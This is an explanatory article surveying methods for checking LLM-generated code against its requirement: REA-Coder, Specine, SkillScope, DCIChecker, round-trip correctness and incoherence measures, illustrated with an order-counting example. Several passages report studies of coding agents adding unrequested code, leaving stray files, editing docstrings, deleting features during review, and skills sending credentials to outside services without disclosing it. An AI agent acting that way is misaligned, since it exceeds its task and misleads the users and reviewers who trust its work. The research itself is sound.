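The hidden parts should determine the program's logic, such as its purpose, an input limit or an output format. Each gap covers a complete phrase or clause, with enough visible text between gaps to keep the sentence understandable. Words such as "input" and "output" stay visible, but their values may be hidden. The comparison has no formula or threshold and relies on the model's judgement. REA-Coder never shows the model the test results, so the restored text is its only information about what is wrong with the code.

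In one published example, a program had to print the number of bonds between three pairs of atoms, in the order (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 1). Despite the questions, the model wrote a program that printed the last two numbers in the wrong order. When the model restored the hidden text from the code, it made the same mistake. REA-Coder strengthened that part of the requirement, and the next program was correct.

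### The orders requirement with a gap

The requirement "Count the orders above 100 euros, leaving out cancelled ones" has two obvious parts to hide. The table shows what a careful model might write with each part hidden in turn.

| Program | "Count the orders [gap], leaving out cancelled ones" | "Count the orders above 100 euros, [gap]" |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct | with a total above 100 | leaving out cancelled ones |
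| B, missing feature | with a total above 100 | and return the number |
| C, extra behaviour | with a total above 100 | leaving out cancelled ones |
| D, changed boundary | with a total of 100 or more | leaving out cancelled ones |
| E, correct, written differently | with a total above 100 | leaving out cancelled ones |

For program D, the comparison step should report that the restored text includes orders of exactly 100 euros and the original doesn't. REA-Coder could turn this difference into the question "Does an order of exactly 100 euros count?" If the model answers incorrectly, REA-Coder adds a line such as "An order of exactly 100 euros does not count", and the model writes the program again.

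Program B's fault appears only in the second column. In the first, the visible text already contains the words "leaving out cancelled ones". Program B doesn't do this, but the model only has to fill the gap, so the task doesn't require it to flag the mismatch. A long requirement has many clauses, and a round of masking can find a missing feature only if it hides the clause that describes that feature.

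Program C gets the same restored text as program A. The requirement has no clause about a log, so none of the hidden text describes the logging of customers' names. The model might mention the log anyway, but nothing in the task prompts it to. Restoring hidden text is a forward check, and it normally doesn't reveal extra behaviour.

The method should handle program E well. The words around a gap lead to restored text in the requirement's own form, so differences in wording are less likely to cause errors in the comparison step. That step must still not count the missing currency as a mismatch.

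In practice, programs C and D might never reach this stage, because both could pass the public tests.

### Guessing from the visible text

In this kind of recovery, the model sees part of the requirement. In the claimcheck experiments, a recovering model that could see the requirement let more faults through than one that couldn't. The visible text can also reveal what belongs in the gap. If the gap covers only one word, as in "leaving out [gap] ones", a model that knows how shops work could write "cancelled" without reading the code, and Program B would then appear to be correct.

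Guesses don't always match the requirement. In *Probeable Problems for Beginner-level Programming-with-AI Contests* (Pawagi and Kumar, 2024), GitHub Copilot solved a programming task correctly from the full description. When Pawagi and Kumar removed some details, Copilot filled them in with reasonable choices, and the resulting program behaved differently. A model that guesses like this while restoring a requirement would raise a false alarm when the requirement is unusual, and it would hide faults in code that should follow a conventional one.

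Suppose the model fills half of the gaps from context instead of from the code, and 80% of those guesses match the requirement. The check would then miss 40% of the faults in the hidden parts before the comparison step. Longer gaps are harder to guess, but the recovered text is more likely to have harmless differences in wording.

A simple control would be to have the model fill the same gaps without the code. If it restores a part correctly without the code, that restoration is weak evidence about the program, and the part could stay visible. Li and colleagues report no such control.

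### How much masking contributes

REA-Coder was tested with four models from 2025 on problems from APPS, xCodeEval, LiveCodeBench-Lite and two versions of CodeContests that differ in the number of hidden tests. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the program passed every hidden test, averaged over the five collections.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder 30B | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Average |
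|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written directly | 46.6 | 14.9 | 57.9 | 63.0 | 45.6 |
| First program after the questions | 58.9 | 33.9 | 65.0 | 74.9 | 58.2 |
| Up to ten rounds, no masking | 64.0 | 38.6 | 66.9 | 77.8 | 61.8 |
| Up to ten rounds, with masking | 68.8 | 46.2 | 70.6 | 80.7 | 66.6 |

The whole system raises the share of problems solved by 21 percentage points over writing the code directly. The questions account for 12.6 of those points, masking for 4.8 and repeated rounds for 3.6. Recovery, through masking, therefore contributes less than a quarter of the gain, although masking helped in all 20 combinations of model and collection. It helped the weakest model most and the strongest least. The whole system used about 21 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as writing the code directly.

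The row without masking is a limited comparison because removing the masking also removes the only step that examines the failed program, so the later rounds have only the requirement to work from. The 4.8-point difference shows that information about the code is useful, but not that filling gaps provides it better than direct judging would, such as having the model list the differences between the requirement and the code.

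Some of the repairs also have little to do with what the requirement means. One APPS task describes a process of repeated subtraction. Qwen3-Coder's program was too slow, partly because it subtracted one step at a time, and the improved requirement advised using the Euclidean algorithm, which is a hint about how to solve the problem. Qwen3-Coder's low starting point may also have another cause. Writing code directly, it solved 16.0% of the APPS problems, fewer than the smaller and older Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved in the tests of Specine.

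### Specine's seven fields

Specine, introduced in *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (Tian and Chen, 2026), appeared in September 2025, before REA-Coder. It has a model write a program and, separately, write tests from the requirement. If the program fails any of these tests or the public ones, the model recovers a specification blind, receiving only the code and describing it in a fixed format. The format has seven fields, shown here with an invented description of program C.

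| Field | Entry for program C |
|---|---|
| Problem background | Processes customers' orders. |
| Functional requirements | Counts the orders that have a total above 100 and are not cancelled. Writes the customer name of each counted order to a log. |
| Input requirements | A list of orders, each with a total, a cancellation mark and a customer name. |
| Output requirements | The number of counted orders. |
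| Test case examples | None in the code. |
| External APIs | `log.write`, which records the names. |
| Additional explanation | An order of exactly 100 does not count. |

A fixed format makes some omissions less likely. The field for external APIs is meant to list every outside function the code uses and its purpose, so the log has a place in the description even if the model would otherwise omit it. The last field prompts the model to mention limits and special cases. For program D, it could include the fact that an order of exactly 100 counts.

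The model then compares this description with the requirement and follows ten rules to choose what to add. It can explain the background, purpose, key concepts, inputs, outputs, examples, edge cases, external functions or error handling, or give a hint. Specine generates a new program from the extended requirement and keeps the addition only if the program passes a larger share of the tests. Public tests take priority over those the model wrote, which may be wrong.

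This rule prevents Specine from repairing program C, even though the log appears in the description. The program passes its tests, so Specine would normally return it without describing it. If a faulty test triggered a description, and the model added "Do not log customers' names", the new program would pass as many tests as the old one, so Specine would discard the addition.

### Recovery compared with test results

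Tian and Chen used four models from 2024 and five collections of competition problems, including a version of APPS with more tests. The table again gives the average percentage of problems solved.

| Method | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written directly | 9.4 | 10.6 | 16.8 | 29.4 | 16.6 |
| Specine without the ten rules | 12.4 | 13.9 | 25.2 | 35.4 | 21.7 |
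| Specine with test results in place of the description | 15.2 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 39.5 | 25.2 |
| Specine | 18.3 | 19.7 | 31.8 | 42.9 | 28.2 |

The share of individual hidden tests that the programs passed rose from 31.8% to 51.3% on average.

Using recovered descriptions scored 3.0 points higher than using test results. Tian and Chen replaced one with the other, so the difference doesn't measure what a description adds when the model has no other information. They also didn't test the two together or give the comparing model the code itself. They mention one problem on which they had a model try to improve the requirement directly, and it failed.

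The ten rules made a larger difference. Without them, the model solved fewer problems than it did with the rules and test results, even though it still had the recovered description. Knowing what the code does was apparently of limited use to these models without a list of things to look for.

Tian and Chen's examination of 60 failures fits this. They traced 25 to a wrong use of the rules, 23 to poor tests and 12 to an inaccurate description of the code, which makes faulty recovery of the specification the least common cause. The proportions are only a rough guide, because they picked the cases as representative.

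The tests are a serious weakness if Specine is used as a check. Only 60% to 73% of the model-written tests were correct, depending on the model and the collection. If each test independently has a 67% chance of being correct, a correct program passes five of them only 14% of the time, so Specine would send most correct programs for repair. It can tolerate this because it returns the program with the best test results, but its decision to start a repair is poor evidence that the code is wrong.

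Specine needs some tests to choose between versions, but they don't have to come from the user. Most people who ask a model for a short program don't supply tests. Without the public tests, Specine still solved 24.5% of the problems on average.

Absolute results vary greatly between studies. In *SpecCoder*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran Specine with the same Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and reported that it solved 37.6% of CodeContests problems in five rounds, while Tian and Chen had reported at most 15.2% in ten rounds. The two studies roughly agree on xCodeEval, with 17.0% and 18.7%. Different tests or problems may explain the CodeContests gap. Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

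In the REA-Coder experiments on four newer models, Specine solved an average of 58.8% of the problems. REA-Coder's first program after the questions, written without any recovery, solved 58.2%. For these models, clarifying the requirement before writing the code worked about as well as describing and correcting the code afterwards.

### When the writer and the checker misread the same words

A model that interprets "above 100 euros" as including exactly 100 will write program D. Specine uses the same model to write tests, which may also count an order of exactly 100, and program D would then pass. REA-Coder uses the same model to write both the reference answers and the answers it compares with them, so a consistent misreading produces matching wrong answers. Only a public test with an order of exactly 100 would stop either system from accepting the program.

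Blind recovery keeps this misreading out of the description step. The model that describes program D sees only the code, and a faithful description still contains "100 or more". But in the comparison step, the model reads the requirement again and may decide that "above 100" and "100 or more" agree.

Let p be the probability that a fault caused by a misreading survives recovery, s the probability that the comparing model shares that misreading, and q the probability that the model detects the difference if it does not share the misreading. The check catches the fault with probability p × (1 − s) × q. If p and q are both 0.9, the check catches 77% of such faults when s is 5% and 32% when s is 60%. Using a different model for the comparison should lower s, although models that learned from similar texts may make similar mistakes.

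No published experiment seems to have measured s. Both systems' results suggest it is well below 1, because many programs improved even though the same model wrote the code, described it and compared the description with the problem. In one of Tian and Chen's examples, GPT-4o-mini misunderstood the two kinds of query in a competition problem. After describing its code and comparing the description with the problem, it explained the queries correctly and wrote a working program. But a failed test had already triggered the comparison, and the instructions told the model to look for misalignment. It might not have found the same mistake in a program that passed.

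An experiment with SpecCoder provides indirect evidence of how much a written misreading of the requirements can affect a model. SpecCoder is a version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B trained to write a specification with almost the same seven fields before it writes code. For each of 200 problems, the researchers had it choose between a correct and a faulty program, and they varied the specification it received.

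| Specification | Correct program chosen |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91% |
| None | 68% |
| One field missing | 60% |
| Some conditions altered, such as a numerical limit | 49% |
| From a different problem | 43% |

With a few conditions in its specification altered, the model did no better than guessing, and worse than with no specification. Altered specifications also made it worse at writing code. On APPS it solved 17.0% of the problems without a specification and 13.2% with an altered one, even though it was still given the original problem. Other models may be less easily misled, because this one was trained to follow its specification, and the researchers altered the specifications on purpose. Still, if REA-Coder or Specine adds a wrong clarification to a requirement, it could have a similar effect on every later step.

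Ambiguous requirements are harder still, because there may be no mistake to find. "Orders above 100 euros" doesn't specify whether the total includes tax. Program A uses `o.total`, so a faithful description mentions "a total above 100", which agrees with the requirement under either reading. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM Based Code Generation* (2025) argues that models struggle to resolve such ambiguity because doing so requires metacognition, the ability to reason about their own understanding. Its method relies instead on input-output examples and on reducing uncertainty in the code a model generates.

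Examples were also among the most useful additions in both systems. Step-by-step explanations of examples improved the test results for 14.5% of the problems in Tian and Chen's experiments, more than any other rule. In REA-Coder, leaving out examples hurt results almost as much as leaving out the purpose of the program. An example with an order of 95 euros before tax and 114 after it would settle the question about the total, but the shop owner has to supply the correct answer. Neither system asks the user, so a model can add its own choice to the requirement, and in later rounds the system treats that choice as part of what the user wanted.

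## SkillScope: finding behaviour that a description does not mention

REA-Coder and Specine would normally accept program C, which counts the right orders but also writes customers' names to a log. SkillScope, which He, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, looks only for extra behaviour. It examines *agent skills*, packages of instructions and code that give an AI agent a reusable ability, such as processing PDF files. Every skill comes with a written description, which users and models rely on to decide when to use it. SkillScope uses this description as the requirement and checks whether the code does security-relevant things that the description doesn't cover.

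### Listing what the code touches

In SkillScope, program analysis does the recovery step instead of a model:

1. Fixed rules search the code for calls in 11 categories, among them reading files, writing files, running system commands, using the network and reading passwords or keys. Each call they find becomes a node in a graph.
2. The node keeps the original code, for example `os.getenv('API_KEY')`. A label such as "reads a file" would hide the difference between a private key and an ordinary data file.
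3. The analysis looks for paths along which data or control passes from one node to another, and each path becomes an edge. If the code reads a key, stores it in a variable and later sends it to a website, an edge joins the reading to the sending.

The rules depend on the categories and not on the description, so this recovery is blind to the description. A misleading comment can't change the graph either. The graph for one PDF-processing skill with eight code files had 250 nodes and 301 edges.

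GPT-5, a model from 2025, then receives the description, the graph and the list of categories in a single prompt. It works out what the description declares, checks each node against it and then checks each edge. It may report only behaviour that falls into one of the categories. A skill is inconsistent if it meets either of two conditions:

- *An object not covered.* The code uses a security-relevant object, such as a type of credential, an outside service, a system permission or a place to store data, that no ability in the description mentions or implies.
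- *A flow not covered.* Data or control crosses a security boundary, for example from a local password to an outside website or from user input to a system command, and the description doesn't cover that path.

Suppose the description is "Read target files and run a fixed analysis workflow", but the code reads an API key and sends it to a website in a web request. The key is an uncovered object, and its path to the website is an uncovered flow.

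SkillScope has a separate result, *coarser description*, for harmless differences where the code only adds detail to a declared ability. For example, the description may mention producing a report, and the code saves it as `output/report.json`. The model can also answer *uncertain* when the graph contains too little evidence.

### Results on 4,556 published skills

He and colleagues collected 4,556 skills that contain code from Anthropic, OpenAI and two community collections. Two of the researchers reviewed every skill without seeing SkillScope's results and found 428 (9.4%) inconsistent. SkillScope flagged 487 skills, 413 of them correctly, for a precision of 84.8% and a recall of 96.5%. It wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the other 4,128 skills. In about half of the 413 cases, the code used a credential and sent it to an outside service, which the description did not cover. Another 1,106 skills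 (24.3%) had a description that was coarser than the code.

These figures count mismatches in the files. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) points out that inspecting files can't establish whether a mismatch has any effect when an agent uses the skill.

The reported recall is probably too high. The reviewers used the same 11 categories as SkillScope, so extra behaviour outside them counted neither as found nor as missed. Each reviewer also took only about nine working days to review all the skills, roughly one a minute, and may have overlooked behaviour in the longer ones. The reviewers agreed with SkillScope on all 1,106 coarser descriptions, which is surprising because classifying them takes judgement.

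Of the 15 inconsistent skills that SkillScope missed, 14 contained calls that its rules didn't recognise. The most common cause of false alarms, accounting for 35 of 74, was a detail that the description already covered in general terms. The prompt may contribute to this, because it forbids the model to infer unstated abilities even though the conditions exempt whatever a declared ability implies.

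He and colleagues also removed parts of the method on a random sample of 300 skills, 38 of them inconsistent.

| Version | Inconsistent skills found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 36 of 38 | 5 | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Without the categories | 34 of 38 | 13 | 72.3% | 89.5% |
| Raw code in place of the graph | 30 of 38 | 3 | 90.9% | 79.0% |
| Raw code, without the categories | 31 of 38 | 16 | 66.0% | 81.6% |

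The last row shows ordinary direct judging. The graph mostly helps the model find inconsistencies, especially in flows between distant parts of the code, and the categories mostly prevent false alarms. The numbers are small, though, and the graph's advantage over raw code is based on only six skills.

### A complete list compared with a free summary

A free-form summary of program C might leave out the log, because a single line that writes to it can look incidental in a function that counts orders. SkillScope's graph includes every call that the rules recognise, however minor it looks.

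Programs A, B, D and E contain no calls in the 11 categories, so their graphs would be empty and SkillScope would accept all four. It would be right to accept A and the rewritten program E, but B wrongly counts cancelled orders and D wrongly counts orders of exactly 100 euros. SkillScope covers only the reverse direction of two-way matching, and only for security-relevant behaviour.

For program C, the graph would contain the node `log.write(o.customer_name)` if the rules recognise this way of writing to a log. The model would then be unlikely to miss the log, but its verdict is harder to predict. The log is an uncovered object, because it is a place to store data and the requirement neither mentions nor implies it. Yet He and colleagues classed 135 skills with undisclosed logging or debugging details as having coarser descriptions, and program C could get the same result if the model classed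 the log as routine. The customer's name is a reason to flag the log, since the categories include identity information. If the log went to an outside service, that flow would be another reason.

The list of undeclared candidates may therefore matter more here than the model's decision on each one. SkillScope outputs both, so the shop owner could see the line about customer names even if the model had excused it.

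However, SkillScope can't detect extra behaviour outside its 11 categories. Suppose the program also marked each counted order as paid. An assignment such as `o.paid = True` matches none of the categories, so the graph would omit it, although the change could cost the shop money. A free-form summary might well mention it.

Requirements would probably also cause more false alarms than skill descriptions do. The requirement "Count the orders above 100 euros" doesn't mention a database or its password, but a complete program may need both to get the orders.

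### Wider definitions of extra behaviour

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for undeclared functions and side effects, including those unrelated to security. They studied tools that models call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. In their main example, a tool described as only looking up the weather also saves each city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Their definition counts this as an inconsistency even if the developer meant no harm, and it would also count program C's log.

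Their results depended heavily on how the question was worded. On 400 human-labelled tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 47% of the inconsistent ones when asked whether the description and code were consistent. It found all of them when asked whether the two were inconsistent, but precision fell from 96% to 79%. Their tool, DCIChecker, asks both questions and uses another model call to settle disagreements, which gave 97% recall and 96% precision.

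That recall is too high because DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 sampled tools, but only 11% of all the tools it checked. Five of the 200 unflagged tools in the sample were inconsistent. If the same share holds for all 15,123 unflagged tools, DCIChecker missed about 380 inconsistent ones, and its recall was closer to 83%.

*SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of categories with a test of effects. Behaviour counts if using the skill can trigger it and it returns a result or changes something outside the package. Writing to a log therefore counts, but creating a counter doesn't. The tool checks the description against the code and the code against the description, and it reports something as missing from either one only after searching all of it. When the researchers dropped this condition, wrong findings rose from 278 to 5,039.

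Meng and colleagues also ran an adapted version of SkillScope with GPT-5.4 on 633 skills, and it detected only 7 of the 319 inconsistent ones. Most of the faults were outside its task, since only 41 of the 442 labelled faults were undeclared behaviour and the rest were missing features or contradictions. But it didn't correctly locate any of those 41. The adaptation may have weakened it, or most of the 41 may fall outside its categories. Either way, SkillScope's high recall on its own dataset doesn't show that it would find extra behaviour under a wider definition.

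### How often coding models add what nobody requested

*Uncovering Weaknesses in Neural Code Generation* (2024) uses the term "gold plating" for features that a model adds without being asked. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), Goel, Steenhoek and Hu give the best measurement of how common these features are. They took 6,728 code changes, written by 18 models, that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, then undid one block of each change at a time and reran the tests.

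On average, 11% of a change's code blocks weren't needed to pass the tests. Of the unneeded blocks that the researchers probed further, 89% altered the program's behaviour, for example by raising an error on certain inputs. On DeepSWE, a collection of larger tasks, about 20% of the blocks were unneeded.

The programmers' own changes did no better on this measure, with 14% of their blocks unneeded on SWE-bench Verified. Some of these blocks surely serve the requirement in ways that no test covers, so the figures are upper limits. A stricter measure also counts a block as needed if the programmers' version has the same effect. The models scored 4.5 percentage points behind the programmers on it, but it favours the programmers by design.

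*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare model-written code changes that passed the tests with the human fix. More than 10% of the changes altered behaviour unrelated to the problem, and about 20% lacked something that the human fix contained. These percentages are rough because the two judges often disagreed about how to categorise a difference.

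Some additions lie outside the code that tests run. In the code-writing tasks of *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), agents left unrequested files behind in 0% to 10% of runs, depending on the agent and the model. For Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 4.7%. Agents also changed the written description inside the function, which they should have left alone, in 2% to 59% of runs. Any check that takes its requirement from that description would therefore have to use the original version.

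### Whether reviewers notice

Goel and colleagues asked 17 of the models to justify every block of their own changes and drop those they couldn't justify. The models found only 35.5% of the unneeded blocks, and about a third of the blocks they dropped were needed. Another method undid every block that could be removed without failing the agent's own tests or the project's older tests. It found 67.3% of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed. A model that hadn't written the code might be a better auditor, but the study didn't test this.

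Asking an agent for a review can lead to unrequested changes. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to review and fix five changes that were already correct. Over 25 runs each, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 100% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 80%. Fable deleted the feature in its other five runs. When a separate checker had reported nothing to fix, all three models left the code unchanged every time.

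*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes how such an addition can get past two reviewing models. The task was to add one option to a program that writes tables. A reviewer asked what would happen if someone called the reading function separately. A second model, assigned to criticise the reviewer, didn't object that this was outside the task. The agent added a new reading function and removed a setting, and its code failed the hidden tests. Without the reviewers, the agent had solved the task with a smaller change.

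Human reviewers remove some unneeded code. *What to Cut?* (2026) studies the functions they delete from agents' pull requests, and it notes that examining every function to decide what to delete is a lot of work. AI reviewers may not reduce that work much, since *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) finds that current ones comment too much on style and too little on correctness and security.

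Stating limits in the requirement could help. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested how often agents take unrequested actions during harmless tasks. Removing the sentence stating what the agent was allowed to do raised Claude Code's rate of such actions from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Such a sentence would also make checking easier. If the shop owner had added "Do not store customers' names", program C would contradict the requirement, and the comparison step would no longer depend on a guess about whether the log was acceptable.

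## Regenerating or sampling programs and comparing what they do

Programs are easier to compare than texts because a computer can run them on the same inputs and check whether the outputs match. Several methods compare programs this way without a reference implementation. Some turn the recovered specification back into a program, and others have a model write several programs for the same requirement.

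### Describing code and writing it again

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, proposed a way to score coding models without hand-written tasks. A model describes a piece of code x in a text y. The researchers then cut x out of its file, and the model writes a replacement x̂ from y and the surrounding lines. *Round-trip correctness* is the average similarity between the replacement and the original:

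RTC(x) = average of sim(x̂, x) over all descriptions y and all replacements x̂

Here sim is 1 if the replacement passes all the tests for that code and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, each model wrote three descriptions of at most 128 characters and one replacement from each description.

Sometimes the model needs no description because the function's name, such as `is_palindrome`, already reveals the task. *Forward lift* corrects for this by subtracting the model's score when the placeholder "TODO: Implement." replaces the description. The table shows HumanEval results, in percent, for four models from 2023.

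| Model | Ordinary benchmark score | Round-trip correctness | Score without a description | Forward lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5 | 8.3 | 8.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4 | 18.9 | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 63.4 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 75.6 | 40.2 | 9.8 | 30.4 |

Gemini Nano 2 has more than half of Gemini Pro's round-trip score, but it would have earned most of that without its descriptions.

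### A good ranking of models with many wrong verdicts

Across seven models, round-trip correctness correlated at 0.96 with the ordinary benchmark score on both HumanEval and ARCADE, a collection of data-science tasks. Models that write better code also tend to write better descriptions, so the two scores rise together.

Despite this correlation, the round trip isn't a good check of a single program. The HumanEval solutions that the models described were all correct. A check that rejected a program whenever the replacement from one round trip failed the tests would have rejected about 60% of them with DeepSeek-Coder and about 92% with PaLM 2-S. Longer descriptions would probably have lowered these rates. The ranking of models can still be right, because it only requires weaker models to fail more often than stronger ones.

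In one example, the code removes the oldest item from a count when a list of recent items is full. Gemini Pro described it three times. One description omitted the condition that the list must be full, one was adequate, and one was wrong. The code was correct but scored 1/3.

### Faults that come through intact

The opposite error, in which faulty code scores perfectly, is more serious for someone checking code. It can happen because the round trip never uses the requirement. Program D wrongly counts orders of exactly 100 euros. An accurate description of D contains "100 or more", so the model writes `>=` again and both programs return the same number for every list. Program B, which wrongly includes cancelled orders, can pass in the same way.

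A high score doesn't guarantee a useful description. Allamanis and colleagues point out that a model could repeat the code as its "description" and then copy it back. They consider this unlikely with ordinary training, but it could happen if developers trained a model to maximise the score.

A description can also omit something important without lowering the score. Suppose the description of program C leaves out the log of customers' names. The replacement has no log but returns the right number, so tests of that number show no difference. Tests in real projects have many such gaps. When Allamanis and colleagues sampled pieces of code that a project's tests executed, they discarded about 40% because deleting the piece changed no test result.

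Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reading Code to Reading Spec*, apply the round trip to whole projects. A model rebuilds the project from a structured specification alone, and the score is the percentage of the original's passing tests that the rebuilt project also passes. The researchers chose not to penalise faults already in the code. If program D fails one of 20 tests, only the other 19 count, and the rebuilt program can score 100% whether it keeps the fault or corrects it.

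When the rebuilt code fails a test, their system revises the specification and the code together and tries again. This could help a check based on recovered specifications, because a failed test may reveal a detail missing from the specification. The check would still have to compare the revised specification with the requirement.

### Chains that start from the requirement

IdentityChain, from Min and colleagues, begins one step earlier, with the requirement. A model writes a program from the requirement, describes it, writes a new program from that description, and repeats the cycle for up to five rounds. After the first program, the method renames the function `func` so that its name can't reveal the task. A score measures how many tests produce exactly the same output, or the same error message, in consecutive programs.

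The chain starts from the requirement, but each program is compared only with the next one, so a model can be consistent by preserving the same error, as Min and colleagues note. Their published rates for 163 HumanEval tasks let us calculate how often three OpenAI models from 2023 and early 2024 did this.

| Model | Correct first programs | Of these, unchanged in behaviour after five rounds | Faulty first programs | Of these, unchanged in behaviour after five rounds |
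|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 117 | 66 (56%) | 46 | 16 (35%) |
| GPT-4 | 122 | 104 (85%) | 41 | 20 (49%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 132 | 97 (73%) | 31 | 14 (45%) |

Correct programs survived more often than faulty ones, so stability is weak evidence of correctness. A check that accepted every program that survived five rounds with GPT-4 would have rejected 15% of the correct programs and accepted 49% of the faulty ones.

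*EVALOOOP* (2025) repeats a similar cycle until the program fails its tests, then counts the rounds it passed. This requires tests with known answers, so it is better suited to comparing models than to checking new code.

### Failed round trips as a measure of what descriptions lose

*Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (Hamidi, Richter and colleagues, 2026) uses failed round trips to help choose good tests. An imperfect round trip produces the faulty program variants needed for this, without anyone having to plan the mutations.

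One of their examples is a function that turns text into a comment. The original function puts a space in front of the text unless the text already starts with a space or one of the characters `!`, `:`, `#`, `'` and `%`. GPT-4o-mini's description didn't specify the characters, and the new version checked for `-`, `=` and `*` instead. Details missing from a description can thus show up as a difference in what the two programs do.

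GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, described 40 methods from five open-source Python projects and wrote ten new versions of each. When the prompt asked for a precise description, only 8 of the 400 versions showed no difference from the original in tests. About a third failed to run properly, and the rest ran but behaved differently. When the prompt asked for a broad description of the method's purpose, only 1 of the 400 versions showed no difference.

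These figures overstate what the descriptions lost. The model can make new mistakes when it writes the code, and it wasn't given the rest of the project, which many methods depend on. The figures also leave out exact copies of the original, which don't count as variants. The original methods contained real bugs, so some of the differences may have been repairs. A control in which the model wrote code from a complete description would help separate what was lost in describing the code from what was lost in regenerating it, but Hamidi and colleagues report none.

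### Counting disagreements between programs

A different approach needs no description of the code. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, have a model write several programs for one requirement and run them on the same inputs. *Incoherence*, I, is the probability that two independently written programs give different outputs on a random input. The error, E, is the probability that one such program gives a wrong output. If each input has one correct output, then

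I ≤ 2E

When two programs disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being wrong, E + E, so incoherence is at most 2E. Incoherence above zero therefore proves that the model sometimes gets this task wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models, the newest from mid-2025, on HumanEval and MBPP. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers generated 1,000 test inputs by randomly changing the collections' sample inputs. Among tasks where the model made some error, the programs disagreed on 66% in HumanEval and 69% in MBPP. They summarise this as finding about two thirds of incorrect programs for the average task, with no false positives.

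However, the measurement counts tasks rather than programs, and a disagreement doesn't identify which program is faulty. Suppose nine samples behave like program A, which is correct, and one behaves like program D. The alarm is justified for the task, but a shop owner who had program A and rejected it because of the alarm would falsely reject a correct program.

The guarantee also fails when a requirement permits several answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a task in which a program replaces the question marks in a text with letters so that the result contains a given string. For the text "??" and the string "a", both "aa" and "ab" are correct, so two correct programs can disagree. In other cases, a disagreement might reveal an ambiguous requirement, such as one that doesn't specify whether an order's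 total includes tax.

### A mistake that every sample shares

Suppose a model writes ten programs for the order-counting requirement, each of which behaves like either A or D. The input contains one live order of exactly 100 euros. The table shows the probability that two programs, drawn at random from the ten with repeats allowed, disagree on this input.

| Programs like A | Programs like D | Wrong outputs | Disagreement |
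|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 3 | 30% | 42% |
| 3 | 7 | 70% | 42% |
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 0% |

If there are only two possible behaviours and a share e of the programs is wrong, two programs chosen at random disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). This probability is highest when half the programs are wrong and falls to zero when all of them are. For example, if every program treats "above 100" as including 100, they all agree and the check misses the fault.

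Agreement is therefore only moderately reassuring. When the ten programs never disagreed, the average share of wrong outputs was still 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% across all tasks. On HumanEval it was 5%, compared with 11%.

The average detection rate also hides large differences between models. An extended version of the paper, *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), gives the rate for each model.

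| Model | MBPP tasks with errors detected | HumanEval tasks with errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 72% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 48% | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 28% |

On HumanEval, Claude 4 Opus gave wrong outputs 6% of the time and Llama 21%, but when one of Claude's programs was wrong, its other programs usually gave the same wrong output. Stronger models' errors aren't always harder to detect, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's were about as detectable as GPT-4o's.

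Detection improves with more samples. With GPT-4o on MBPP, it rose from 40% with two programs to 72% with ten and 81% with fifty. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes the model choose less probable words more often, also increased detection from 54% to 81%. Part of these gains may come from how detection is counted. Larger or more random samples add tasks on which only an occasional program is wrong, and disagreements are easiest to find on those tasks.

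### Rewording the requirement

Metamorphic prompt testing tries to make the programs more varied by rewording the request. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, had GPT-4 (November 2023 version) write a program for each HumanEval requirement. The model then paraphrased the requirement five times and wrote a program for each paraphrase. Unlike incoherence, this method accepts or rejects a particular program. It rejects the original if more than half of the others differ from it on at least one of up to 20 generated inputs.

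Of the 164 original programs, 24 were faulty. The table compares the method with two variants.

| Method | Faulty programs detected | Correct programs falsely rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Five paraphrases, majority rule | 75.0% | 8.6% |
| Same requirement repeated, majority rule | 58.3% | 7.1% |
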